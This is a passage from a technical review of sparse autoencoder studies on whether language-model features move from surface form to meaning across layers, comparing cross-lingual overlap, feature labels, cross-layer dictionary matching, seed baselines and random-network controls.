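| All three | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | Brief initial drop, climb to a peak of 0.57, then a decline |

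The two texts in the last comparison share only their content. English and Russian sentences with unrelated content had an average overlap of 0.13. An average text activates about 22 features at layer 31. Two texts with 22 active features each share 16 of them at an overlap of 0.57 and five at an overlap of 0.13.

The curve for shared meaning rises from the first few layers to the lower middle of the network and then falls. A completed stage that turned form into meaning should produce a plateau, unless later layers undid its work. The curve has no plateau and does not show a boundary after which features are semantic. The rise is spread over many layers, which favours a gradual shift in the first half of the network. The only change Karne describes as sharp is the loss of overlap between scripts close to the output, which is a shift from shared meaning towards form.

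The small initial drop may come from punctuation. Most of the sentences probably end in a full stop, which looks the same in every script, so the vectors at the last token could start out alike and diverge once attention brings in the rest of the sentence.

Karne also varied the dictionary on the same model. Increasing the width from 16,384 to 262,144 features lowered the overlap throughout but barely changed the shape of the curve. Letting more features be active also had little effect on the shape. This counts against the weak artefact reading as far as width and sparsity are concerned, but all of these dictionaries belong to one family, Gemma Scope 2, so they could share a bias. Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope gave lower overlaps and a peak in the middle of the network. The choice of token matters more. Averaging over all tokens in a sentence made the results erratic from layer to layer,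 so the curve describes the end of a sentence and may not hold at other positions.

Individual features can become more invariant to wording with depth while becoming less invariant to language. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. These features failed to fire on an English paraphrase 14.8% of the time at layer 16 and 7.3% at layer 53. On the Serbian versions, the failure rate rose from 21.0% to 30.1%. Failures were about equally common in the Latin and Cyrillic scripts at layer 16, but 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic at layer 53. Whether these features appear to become more semantic with depth therefore depends on whether they are tested on English paraphrases or Serbian versions.

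Some failures do not show that a feature missed its concept. Karne inspected 60 failures by hand and found that only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept at least in part. In the other cases, the label covered only part of what activated the feature, so the feature's inactivity on the Serbian sentence did not contradict the label.

### Layer profiles from labelled features

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* reports the share of each feature type by layer in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, using GPT-4 labels with human checks. Lexical features make up 55% of the dictionary at layer 0, and their share falls steadily in later layers. Semantic features peak at 41% at layer 24. Prediction features, whose activation follows the model's uncertainty about the next token, peak at 37% at layer 44.

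This is the clearest count of the shift, and it also shows prediction features replacing semantic ones in the last layers. The location of these changes is approximate, because the study trained SAEs only on every fourth layer. The study also assigned each feature to just one category, so a late feature that both tracks a meaning and helps to predict the next word may have been counted as a prediction feature. This would exaggerate the fall in semantic features.

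The same study also tested the features without relying on the labels alone, by using features from each layer to predict brain activity in eight people who listened to stories. At layer 4, predictions from the features labelled semantic had a correlation of 0.098, barely better than the 0.091 for an equal number of random features. The difference grew to 0.051 at layer 12, 0.084 at layer 20 and 0.087 at layer 24, then shrank to 0.044 at layer 36 and 0.025 at layer 44. Like the overlap between English and Russian, this advantage rises and falls without an obvious jump.

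In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a steadier rise. They replaced free-text labels with a small formal language, in which a symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word and a field matches a category such as colours. These components can be combined or restricted to a context. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions in this language for 1,000 features per layer in GPT-2 Small and in two dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. With depth, the descriptions became longer, lexemes rarer and fields more common.

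The growing share of fields is evidence of a move towards meaning, but greater length is not, because a description can also be long when the feature has no coherent pattern. Boggust and colleagues show one that lists "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and other unrelated items. Token entropy has the same weakness. The descriptions are also noisy, because GPT-4o-mini produced identical ones only 34% of the time when it saw different samples of a feature's passages. Averaging over 1,000 features should remove most of this noise, unless later features are systematically harder to describe.

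The choice of labelling model can affect how strongly surface features appear to return in late layers. In Karne's study, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite both labelled the dictionary features that were active on an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and a separate classifier sorted the labels. The share of Claude's labels that did not describe content was 30% at layer 16, 27% at layer 40 and 45% at layer 53. For Gemini's labels, it was 30%, 21% and 30%. From layer 40 to layer 53, the share therefore rose by 18 percentage points with Claude's labels but by only 9 with Gemini's.

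Language-specific features can be identified from activation rates, without written labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* compared these rates across 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. It found 540 features specific to one language, mostly in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. These SAEs reconstruct the output of each feed-forward block, so they capture what the block adds and exclude what the residual stream carries forward. The language-specific features in late layers therefore suggest that later blocks write language-specific content, which fits the decline in overlap between languages that Karne found. The 15-language study kept only features active on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language, which rules out most features for particular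 concepts. Some of the widely shared early features may respond to punctuation or sentence structure.

### Surface features in late layers

A model must end by predicting tokens, so we would expect some return towards surface features in its later layers. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (*The Birth of Knowledge*, 2025) looked for this return by training SAEs on single layers of Pythia-12B and applying them to activations from other layers. Features from layers 0 and 2 were highly active at first, faded sharply in the middle of the network and partly returned towards the end, most clearly at the output. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near their own layer, while those from layer 30 stayed active through the upper layers.

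Sawmya and colleagues also found three blocks when they compared the directions of the activations themselves: layers 1 to 3, layers 4 to 35 and layer 36. A vector's direction can change for many reasons, so the comparison does not show that meaning starts at layer 4.

The returning features are suggestive, but the dictionaries were unusually small. They had 512 features for a stream of 5,120 dimensions, and only 211 of those features ever fired during training. They were TopK dictionaries with $k = 1$, so they selected exactly one feature for every vector, even one unlike anything in the layer the dictionary was trained on. All the vectors also came from the last token of multiple-choice exam questions. The experiment supports the idea that early directions become relevant again near the output, which would fit the right arm of the U in Gemma, but it does not establish which surface information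 returns.

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the most selective features in later layers also depend mainly on form. It compares 688 short texts that express the same content in different forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The author examined four layers of GPT-2 Small, from layer 6 up, and four of Gemma 2 9B, from layer 23 up. For each category and form, the post lists the features that respond to those texts and rarely to texts from other categories. The lists for two forms of the same category had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma. If each list held five features, two lists would share between one and two on average.

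The full activation vectors gave a different result. In GPT-2, their average cosine similarity was 0.50 for texts from the same category and 0.14 for texts from different categories. In Gemma, the figures were 0.83 and 0.70. So a few highly selective features may track form while the dictionary as a whole groups texts by topic.

This evidence is weak. The overlap of selective features was measured on 19 pairs of forms, and in about a third of them the lists had nothing in common, so a few pairs could shift the average considerably. An earlier post in the series reached the same result for GPT-2, but it used the same texts, so it is not an independent replication. Several of the "topics", including Python code, non-English phrases, formal prose and social media posts, are also kinds of form, so texts could cluster by them because of vocabulary or punctuation. The comparison left out both models'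 early layers, so it cannot show whether form became less important with depth. In Gemma, the post finds clustering by topic only at the final layer, which is hard to reconcile with Karne's peak in the lower middle of a related model.

The split between selective features and whole vectors is still plausible, because Huang and colleagues also found that common features survive a paraphrase far more often than rare ones. The split also affects how to read a layer profile. Counting features gives a rare spelling detector the same weight as a feature active on half of all texts, while comparing activation vectors gives more weight to strongly active features. A feature count could therefore show a late layer full of surface features even when a vector comparison shows that the layer groups texts by meaning.

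## Comparing the dictionaries of different layers

Labels and vocabulary projections describe one layer at a time, but researchers can also compare the dictionaries of two layers directly. If the shift is a computational stage, the dictionaries just below and just above it should differ sharply. Such comparisons show a sharp break in GPT-2 Small, but between layers 0 and 1. They also rarely include a baseline comparison between two dictionaries trained on the same layer.

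### Matching features and subspaces

A comparison begins by pairing up the features of the two dictionaries. For feature $i$ in dictionary $A$, the usual partner is the feature in dictionary $B$ whose decoder column points in the most similar direction:

$$m_i = \max_j \cos\left(d_i^A,\, d_j^B\right).$$

Feature $i$ counts as matched if $m_i$ exceeds a cutoff. This rule lets several features share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids that by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, but the choice of rule hardly matters in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of features that the two rules match.

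The cutoff matters more. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and a cosine of 0.3 to about 73 degrees. Some similarity arises by chance, because the search picks the best of many candidates. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the best of 24,576 random candidates typically lies about 4.1 standard deviations above zero. That puts the best chance match at about 0.15 for the GPT-2 Small dictionaries. The same calculation gives about 0.08 for 16,384 candidates in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

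Two dictionaries can also cover the same region of the space with different individual features. Principal angles measure this. For each dictionary, take the $k$ perpendicular directions along which its decoder columns vary most, and write them as the columns of matrices $U$ and $V$. The singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the $k$ principal angles $\theta_i$ between the two subspaces. Cho and colleagues use $k = 50$ and average the cosines:

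$$\mathrm{align} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\cos\theta_i .$$

Identical subspaces score 1 and fully perpendicular ones score 0. A floor and a wall score 0.5 because they share one line (cosine 1) and are otherwise perpendicular (cosine 0).

Unrelated subspaces score above zero as well. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has an expected squared projection of $k/d$ onto any fixed $k$-dimensional subspace. Averaging over the $k$ directions of a random second subspace gives

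$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i\right] = \frac{k}{d}.$$

For random subspaces with $k = 50$, the root mean square cosine is about 0.26 at $d = 768$ and 0.15 at $d = 2{,}304$. The alignment score is the mean cosine, which for these subspaces is roughly 85% as large, or 0.22 and 0.13.

### The break after layer 0

Cho and colleagues applied both measures to neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, with a cutoff of 0.3 for matching features:

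| Layers compared | GPT-2 Small, alignment | GPT-2 Small, unmatched features | Gemma-2-2B, alignment | Gemma-2-2B, unmatched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.26 | 86.8% | 0.23 | 82.8% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 16.0% | 0.36 | 51.9% |
| 2 to 5, in single steps | 0.95–0.96 | 30–40% | 0.34–0.42 | Under 5% |
| From layer 5 on | 0.92 on average | 30–40% | 0.51 on average | Under 5% |
| Random subspaces | 0.22 | – | 0.13 | – |

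In GPT-2 Small, the alignment between layers 0 and 1 is barely above chance, so the main directions of the two dictionaries are almost unrelated. Most layer-0 features have no match in layer 1, even with a loose cutoff. Between layers 1 and 2, the alignment is 0.95. Gemma-2-2B has a similar share of unmatched features between layers 0 and 1, but its alignment starts at nearly twice the chance level, rises slowly and stays far below 0.9.

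The two measures also give different results for the later layers. In GPT-2 Small, the main directions hardly change, but about a third of the features have no partner. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly every feature has a partner, but the main directions align only moderately. The Gemma Scope dictionaries share a starting seed, which may help individual features match. The subspace measure is also less reliable when a dictionary's features spread almost evenly over many directions, because small differences then decide which directions rank among the top 50. The weaker alignment in Gemma could therefore reflect an unstable ranking as well as a change in the model.

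### Where layer 0 is

Cho and colleagues do not state where their SAEs read the residual stream, but they attribute the break to layer 0 encoding token identity before attention can move information between positions. This places GPT-2's layer 0 before the first block, which fits the res-jb dictionaries, since they read the stream as it enters each block. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) treats Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries as reading the output of each layer. The step from layer 0 to layer 1 therefore spans the first block in GPT-2 but the second block in Gemma.

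Before GPT-2's first block, the residual stream is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. A feature there can group related words, because their embeddings are similar, but it cannot distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money. The break in GPT-2 therefore marks the point where context first enters the stream. It may also occur because some features fit the raw embeddings well but don't fit any later layer.

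The features most closely tied to surface form are concentrated in layer 0. Of the 364 features in GPT-2 Small that pass the single-token test at its standard cutoffs, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. Layer 1 has 17, and no later layer has more than four.

These 331 features are only 1.35% of the layer-0 dictionary, even though every feature in that dictionary can depend only on the token and its position. The test is evidently very strict, so a low count in a later layer does not show that surface features are rare there. The cutoff for complete words alone excludes most candidates, since 4,227 features pass across the twelve layers without it.

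Single-token features also carry over across the break better than other features. Cho and colleagues compared each layer-0 feature's similarity to layer 1 with the similarity of random pairs of vectors. Single-token features scored 10.7 standard deviations above the random average, and all other features scored 4.0. If each score refers to the best partner among 24,576 candidates, chance alone would produce about 4.1, so the other features would have essentially no counterpart in layer 1. If the break marked a change from surface to meaning, we would expect the opposite result, because single-token features represent form most purely.

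The break is therefore little evidence for or against a shift to meaning at mid-depth. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, features labelled semantic peak halfway up the network, but the alignment in GPT-2 Small does not drop around its middle layers. The absence of a drop is evidence against a sharp boundary there, at least in the 50 main directions, but not against a gradual change. If 65% of features had a partner at each step, independently of earlier steps, only about 12% would have an unbroken chain of partners after five steps. Dictionaries can therefore change almost completely over the middle of a network even when those of neighbouring layers look similar.

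### Token features under different SAE families

Cho and colleagues found 46 times fewer single-token features in Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope than in Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope. The different SAE recipes may explain much of this gap, but the language models also differ and could account for some of it.

The test also contributes, because it depends on activation values that, according to Cho and colleagues, change when Llama Scope's dictionaries are converted from TopK to JumpReLU. They therefore built a second test that uses no activations. A feature passes if the highest cosine between its decoder column and any token embedding exceeds 0.2, and the relative gap between its two highest cosines, $(c_1 - c_2)/c_1$, is above the 99th percentile for that layer.

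By this test, the Llama dictionaries have 2,872 single-token features (0.27% of all features) and the Gemma-2-9B dictionaries have 3,759 (0.55%). The gap shrinks from a factor of 46 to a factor of two. However, the percentile rule admits at most about 1% of any layer, so it could hide a larger difference. The same ceiling limits a comparison of eight training methods at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Six of the methods gave between 0.92% and 0.99%, perhaps only because all six reached the maximum.

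The ceiling also affects the contrast between GPT-2, which has 91% of its single-token features in layer 0, and Gemma-2-2B, where no layer has more than about 6%. The GPT-2 count comes from the activation test and the Gemma count from the percentile test. Since the percentile test cannot select more than 1% of the features in any layer, its count would be spread over many layers even if most of Gemma's single-token features were in layer 0.

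Better evidence comes from two Gemma models for which Cho and colleagues applied the same test to two SAE families. One is Gemma Scope and the other a set of BatchTopK dictionaries from the research community, with twice as many features per layer. The shares below are relative to the width of each dictionary:

| Language model | SAE family | Share at layer 0 | Highest share after layer 0 | Lowest share |
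|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 0.50% | 0.96%, layer 2 | 0.31%, layer 19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.79% | 0.98%, layer 6 | 0.20%, layer 1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 0.54% | 0.92%, layer 8 | 0.34%, layer 2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 0.72% | 0.51%, layer 23 | 0.08%, layer 5 |

In Gemma-3-1B, the share of token features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries is highest in the lower middle of the network. In the BatchTopK dictionaries, the same layers have very few token features, and the share rises towards the output. Both sets of dictionaries are for the same language model, so its computation cannot explain the difference. This is the most direct support in these data for the weak artefact reading, because the dictionary method determines where the surface features appear to be.

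The families differ in width as well as recipe, and the test includes only the most selective features of each layer. Because Gemma's embeddings are tied, the test also cannot distinguish late features that predict a token from early ones that recognise it. The profiles therefore show only that one kind of surface feature has no fixed location across families, not how the balance between surface and semantic features changes.

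### Removing token features at different depths

Cho and colleagues also removed single-token features one at a time and measured the change in the logit of each feature's own token. For comparison, they removed other features of similar strength from the same dictionary. They ran this test on every layer in seven combinations of language model and SAE family, for a total of 208 tests. In 178 of them, removing the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the comparison features did. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 are in Gemma-3-1B.

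The effect grows with depth in Gemma-2-2B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the average drop in the logit grows from 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last quarter. With the BatchTopK dictionaries, it grows from 0.006 to 0.182. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest drop is 1.83, at layer 1, and the drops near the output are around 0.3.

Removing features from early layers had 4 to 16 times more total effect on the layers that followed than removing them from later layers. Cho and colleagues measured this effect with the logit lens, which multiplies the stream at each later layer by the unembedding matrix, and recorded how the resulting token scores changed. Part of the difference is built into the measure, because a feature at layer 2 has many more later layers to disturb than one at layer 22.

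These results suggest that token information still affects the output after the middle of the network. That would be surprising if a stage there replaced surface information with meaning, but it is compatible with a stage that adds meaning and keeps token information. However, as with the counts, late token features may be predicting the next token, so their effects may not come from the original input.

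The effects of removal also vary between SAE families on the same model. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. Cho and colleagues also used the logit lens at the same layer to measure recovery, the share of features whose token's rank number no more than about doubled after the removal. Recovery was 91% with Gemma Scope and 68% with BatchTopK. High recovery suggests that other features in the layer represent the same token.

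A closer comparison paired 627 features from the two families, matching those that respond to the same token at the same layer of the same Gemma model. Removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for its Gemma Scope partner. The choice of activation function does not explain this difference. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, with width held constant, removing JumpReLU features lowered the rank by 311 places and removing TopK features by 200, so the method that limits the number of active features had the weaker effect.

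Llama Scope has the highest recovery, at 96% to 98%. But Cho and colleagues tested it only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and they tested no other SAE family on those models. The high recovery could be due to the models, Llama Scope's training recipe, or both.

### How much two dictionaries for one layer differ

The baseline overlap between dictionaries of the same layer can be low. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, the overlap was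 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

The effect on a comparison between layers is easiest to see in a simple model. Let $r$ be the share of features that a second training run on the same layer recovers, and let $q$ be the share of features that persist from one layer to the next. If the two are independent, the expected match between separately trained dictionaries for the two layers is

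$$m = q\,r.$$

The same match can indicate very different amounts of change between layers, depending on $r$. Suppose a study finds a match of 40%. If $r$ is 0.42, then $q$ is about 0.95 and almost no features have changed. If $r$ is 0.90, then $q$ is about 0.44 and more than half of the features have changed.

The baseline depends on how the dictionaries are built and trained. In Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from different seeds overlapped less when they were wider or had more active features, and more when they were trained for longer. In GPT-2, ReLU dictionaries were more stable across seeds than TopK ones, and earlier work with smaller ReLU dictionaries had reported that more than 90% of features were shared. A comparison of layers that uses TopK dictionaries could therefore find a much lower match than one that uses ReLU dictionaries, even on the same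 model.

The baseline also depends on depth. Paulo and Belrose report that the overlap between seeds is almost constant in the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. Even if a model changed by the same amount at every layer, separately trained dictionaries would therefore match less well at both ends of the network, and a raw comparison would show apparent breaks near the input and output.

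Gerasimov and colleagues offer a possible reason for the low overlap in early layers. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the others, with a cutoff of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but few features were near that average, since many reappeared in almost every dictionary and a smaller group in almost none.

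The unstable group consists largely of surface features. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of the written explanations for unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. If this also holds at other depths, a layer with many surface features will match any other dictionary poorly, including a second one for the same layer. The surface-to-semantic shift could then make early layers seem to change faster than they do.

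Differences in training seed probably don't explain the break in GPT-2 Small. Between layers 1 and 2, 84% of features have a match, so if the res-jb dictionaries were trained from different seeds, this can account for at most the 16% left unmatched. Between layers 0 and 1, only 13% match. Seeds alone could explain that only if the layer-0 dictionary were exceptionally unstable, and nobody has reported comparing layer-0 dictionaries trained from different seeds. The subspace result supports the same conclusion. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features span similar subspaces in different runs, even though the individual features do not recur, so a change of seed should affect the alignment score less than it affects the match between features.

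The Gemma Scope dictionaries share a starting seed, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Correcting for this would require a second set of dictionaries trained from other seeds.

Similar training results are not enough to establish a baseline, because two dictionaries can reconstruct a layer equally well with different features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs at layers 2, 6 and 10 were robust to a change of seed, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

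Dictionaries that match well can also have different features active on the same text. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Pythia-160M with 40 active features per token. After pairing, the decoder columns had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of features active on a token had an overlap of only 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 shared features out of 40. They also prove that two equally accurate encoders can select different features from a perfectly stable dictionary. Comparisons based on which features fire, such as the overlap between a sentence and its translation, therefore need their own baseline when they use separately trained dictionaries.

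Two layers may contain the same information even when a feature in one layer's dictionary has no partner in the other's. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another is active. A specific concept within a broader one can therefore force the dictionary to divide the broader one differently, even though the model may represent both.

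### Following features through the layers

Lawson and colleagues avoid matching features between layers by using one dictionary for all of a model's layers. They trained such a dictionary for each of several models, mainly from the Pythia family, treating the vector after each block as a separate training example.

Contrary to expectation, many features were active at only one layer for a given token, though the same feature was often active at several layers across many tokens. The variance in the layers where a feature was active was about a hundred times greater across tokens than for a single token. The pattern remained after applying a learned transformation that makes the layers' coordinate systems more similar.

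This variation fits the possibility that the shift is an abrupt processing step with no fixed place in the network. It is weaker evidence against a stage, because Lawson and colleagues did not sort the features into surface and semantic ones. Their dictionaries also kept only 32 features active at each layer, so a feature could disappear because others grew stronger, even if its content stayed in the stream. The training data excluded the embeddings before the first block, so the experiment cannot test the break at GPT-2's layer 0.

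Crosscoders share feature activations across layers but give each feature a separate direction for each one. In a simple form,

$$z = \sigma\left(\sum_\ell W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}.$$

A crosscoder of this form gives each feature a separate decoder column at each layer, so a feature can change direction between layers and still be the same feature. The length of each column shows how strongly the feature contributes at that layer. But $z$ has only one value per feature for each token, so a feature's relative contributions at different layers are the same for every token. The crosscoder can therefore show a feature's average location but not whether that location varies between tokens, which Lawson and colleagues' design can show.

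Flow graphs use separate dictionaries to trace the origin of each feature. Laptev and colleagues compare a residual-stream feature with the dictionaries for the previous layer's output, the current attention output and the current feed-forward output. A close match in the previous layer suggests that the feature was carried forward, while a close match only in a block's output suggests that the block created it. This method comes closer to the definition of a computational stage than comparing residual streams alone, because it separates new content from old.

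In Gemma-2-2B, they checked which of these partners were active at the same time as the feature and found three approximate ranges of layers. Up to layer 5, many features had no active partner in any of the three places. Layers 6 to 15 were fairly stable. From layer 16, more features came from the previous layer, and after layer 18 fewer came from feed-forward blocks. The model may build many new features in the early range, but a feature may also lack a partner because the other dictionaries failed to recover it. The method does not show whether the new features are semantic.

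Laptev and colleagues also removed a feature's partner to see whether the feature itself switched off. Removing the closest partner switched the feature off more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. Similarity between directions is therefore some evidence of a causal link, so the flow graph is more than a geometric comparison. The shared seed in Gemma Scope may still affect how many features appear to come from the previous layer.

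Features can also be linked by their activations. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) paired features in neighbouring layers whose activations correlate. Many simply carried over from one layer to the next, while others behaved like logical combinations of earlier features, such as one that fires only when two earlier ones both fire. Some became more specialised in later layers. This specialisation complicates the idea of a single move towards abstraction, since a feature can depend on more context while applying to fewer cases.

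Researchers can also apply one layer's dictionary to other layers. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) did this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* to study features that disappear when a noun gets an adjective, as when "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel". They compared the features active on the noun itself in 200 sets of phrases, using Gemma 3 270M and other models. Between 20% and 60% of the original features typically disappeared, and the loss was often greater in deeper layers.

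They then applied the same layer's dictionary to all earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer when the model processed the longer phrase. A feature can therefore be missing at one layer even though the model represented its content a few layers before. The share was lower in early and late layers. The dictionary may have failed in some of those cases, because an SAE trained on one layer receives unfamiliar vectors when applied to another.

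A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a feature for shovels should remain active. If the growing loss means that the set of active features becomes more sensitive to context with depth, later layers are not "semantic" simply in the sense of holding a more stable list of concepts.

### Training only on what a later layer adds

An ordinary dictionary mixes what earlier layers wrote with what later ones added. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tried to remove the part that is predictable from an earlier layer. For an earlier layer $a$ and a later layer $b$, they fit a linear map with an offset and train the SAE on the remainder:

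$$r_b = h_b - (A\,h_a + c).$$

The matrix $A$ and the vector $c$ come from a regression on sample texts. The method rebuilds the full vector at layer $b$ by adding the prediction from layer $a$ back to the SAE's output.

In Pythia-1.4B, they applied this to layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. Depending on sparsity, the new dictionaries explained 78% to 86% of the variance in the full activations, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary ones. But their decoder columns were less similar to one another, and replacing the activations at all four layers with reconstructions from clean activations damaged the model's predictions less. In Gemma-2-9B, when each replacement affected the input to later ones, the new dictionaries increased prediction loss about half as much as ordinary ones. The carried-forward information evidently takes up capacity that an ordinary SAE could use to describe other parts of the activation.

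This design could help locate the shift. If semantic features in the remainder increased suddenly at one depth, that would be better evidence for a computational stage than the same increase in a dictionary for the full stream. Poduval and colleagues did not count semantic features in the remainder, and their layers are too far apart to locate a narrow boundary.

The remainder also only approximates newly computed content. If a block computes a linear function of the earlier vector, the regression removes the result. The regression uses only the vector at the same position, so a meaning that attention copies from another token may appear new even though the model computed it earlier. A rise in semantic content could therefore reflect meaning moving between positions rather than being created.

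### The shape of a dictionary

Some properties of a dictionary can be compared across layers without matching features at all. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, treated the decoder columns of each dictionary as a cloud of points and measured how it spreads in different directions. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ of the cloud's covariance matrix give the variance along each of its main directions. They approximately follow a power law,

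$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}.$$

If the cloud spread equally in all directions, $\alpha$ would be 0. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the hundredth direction would have a tenth of the variance of the first, and if $\alpha$ were 1, it would have a hundredth. Li and colleagues found the largest $\alpha$ in the middle layers, so the features there are concentrated along fewer directions than in other layers.

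Unlike the break after layer 0, this change occurs at the depth where the shift to meaning would be expected if it were a computational stage. But a steeper slope need not reflect meaning. In Gemma-2-2B, layer-0 activations for a set of words vary most along a direction that mainly tracks word length. A few strong directions can therefore represent form, topic or something else that many features share.

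Cho and colleagues measured shape differently, estimating the cloud's local dimension from the distances between neighbouring decoder columns, excluding single-token features. In GPT-2 Small, the local dimension rises from 118 at layer 0 to 398 in the middle and 422 at the end. In Gemma-2-2B, it rises from 180 to 499 and then 512. It therefore stays high after the middle, whereas the eigenvalue slope is steepest in the middle. The two measures can differ because local dimension describes how features spread within small neighbourhoods, while the slope describes the cloud as a whole. Both suggest that dictionaries change shape with depth, but neither identifies a boundary between surface and semantic features.

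## Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

All the dictionaries discussed so far come from trained language models, so they cannot show how much of the shift would appear in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues compared trained and random networks and found that the two often receive similar explanation scores, but that token entropy rises with depth only in the trained ones.

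### What a null model has to hold fixed

A null model for the strong artefact reading should lack what the network learned but keep everything else that could shape a dictionary, including the architecture, tokenizer, text, SAE training setup and feature-labelling procedure. It should also keep the scale of the weights, which affects how much each block adds to the residual stream.

No single control meets all these requirements, so Heap and colleagues compared five conditions:

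| Condition | Weights | Input vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned embeddings |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before any training | Untrained embeddings |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Random embeddings, fixed for each token |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same kind of noise | Learned embeddings |
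| Noise input | Learned | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

The re-randomised networks preserve the scale of the learned weights, unlike the step-0 network. The variant that keeps the learned embeddings also retains some information about language, since related words have similar embeddings. If only that variant had shown a shift, the embeddings could have been the source.

The noise-input condition instead checks that an explanation can score badly under the scoring procedure. The same word gets an unrelated vector each time it appears, so a feature has no stable connection to the text and an explanation of it should do no better than chance. Similar controls exist for measures that need no dictionary. For example, intrinsic dimension can be measured on shuffled text or in untrained checkpoints, and layer interventions can be applied to untrained models.

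### Similar explanation scores

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 64 features per dimension and 32 active features per token. They trained an SAE at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B.

Llama-3.1-70B wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, then acted as the judge in the fuzzing test. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

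In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise-input condition stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures such as explained variance were also often similar. The re-randomised networks resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 network did, which suggests weight scale matters for a null model.

The similarity is weaker in small models. In Pythia-70M, the random networks scored lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agrees with this, in which explanation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Dictionary width might explain why small models differ from large ones. At 64 features per dimension, the dictionary for Pythia-70M has 32,768 features, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The dictionary for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144, enough for several features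 per token. However, varying the width of the Pythia-160M dictionaries by a factor of eight did not change how the conditions ranked, so width is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Explanation scores can also be similar for dictionaries that differ greatly. In Pythia-1B, SAEs with only two features per dimension and four active features reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAEs did, but their explanation scores were close.

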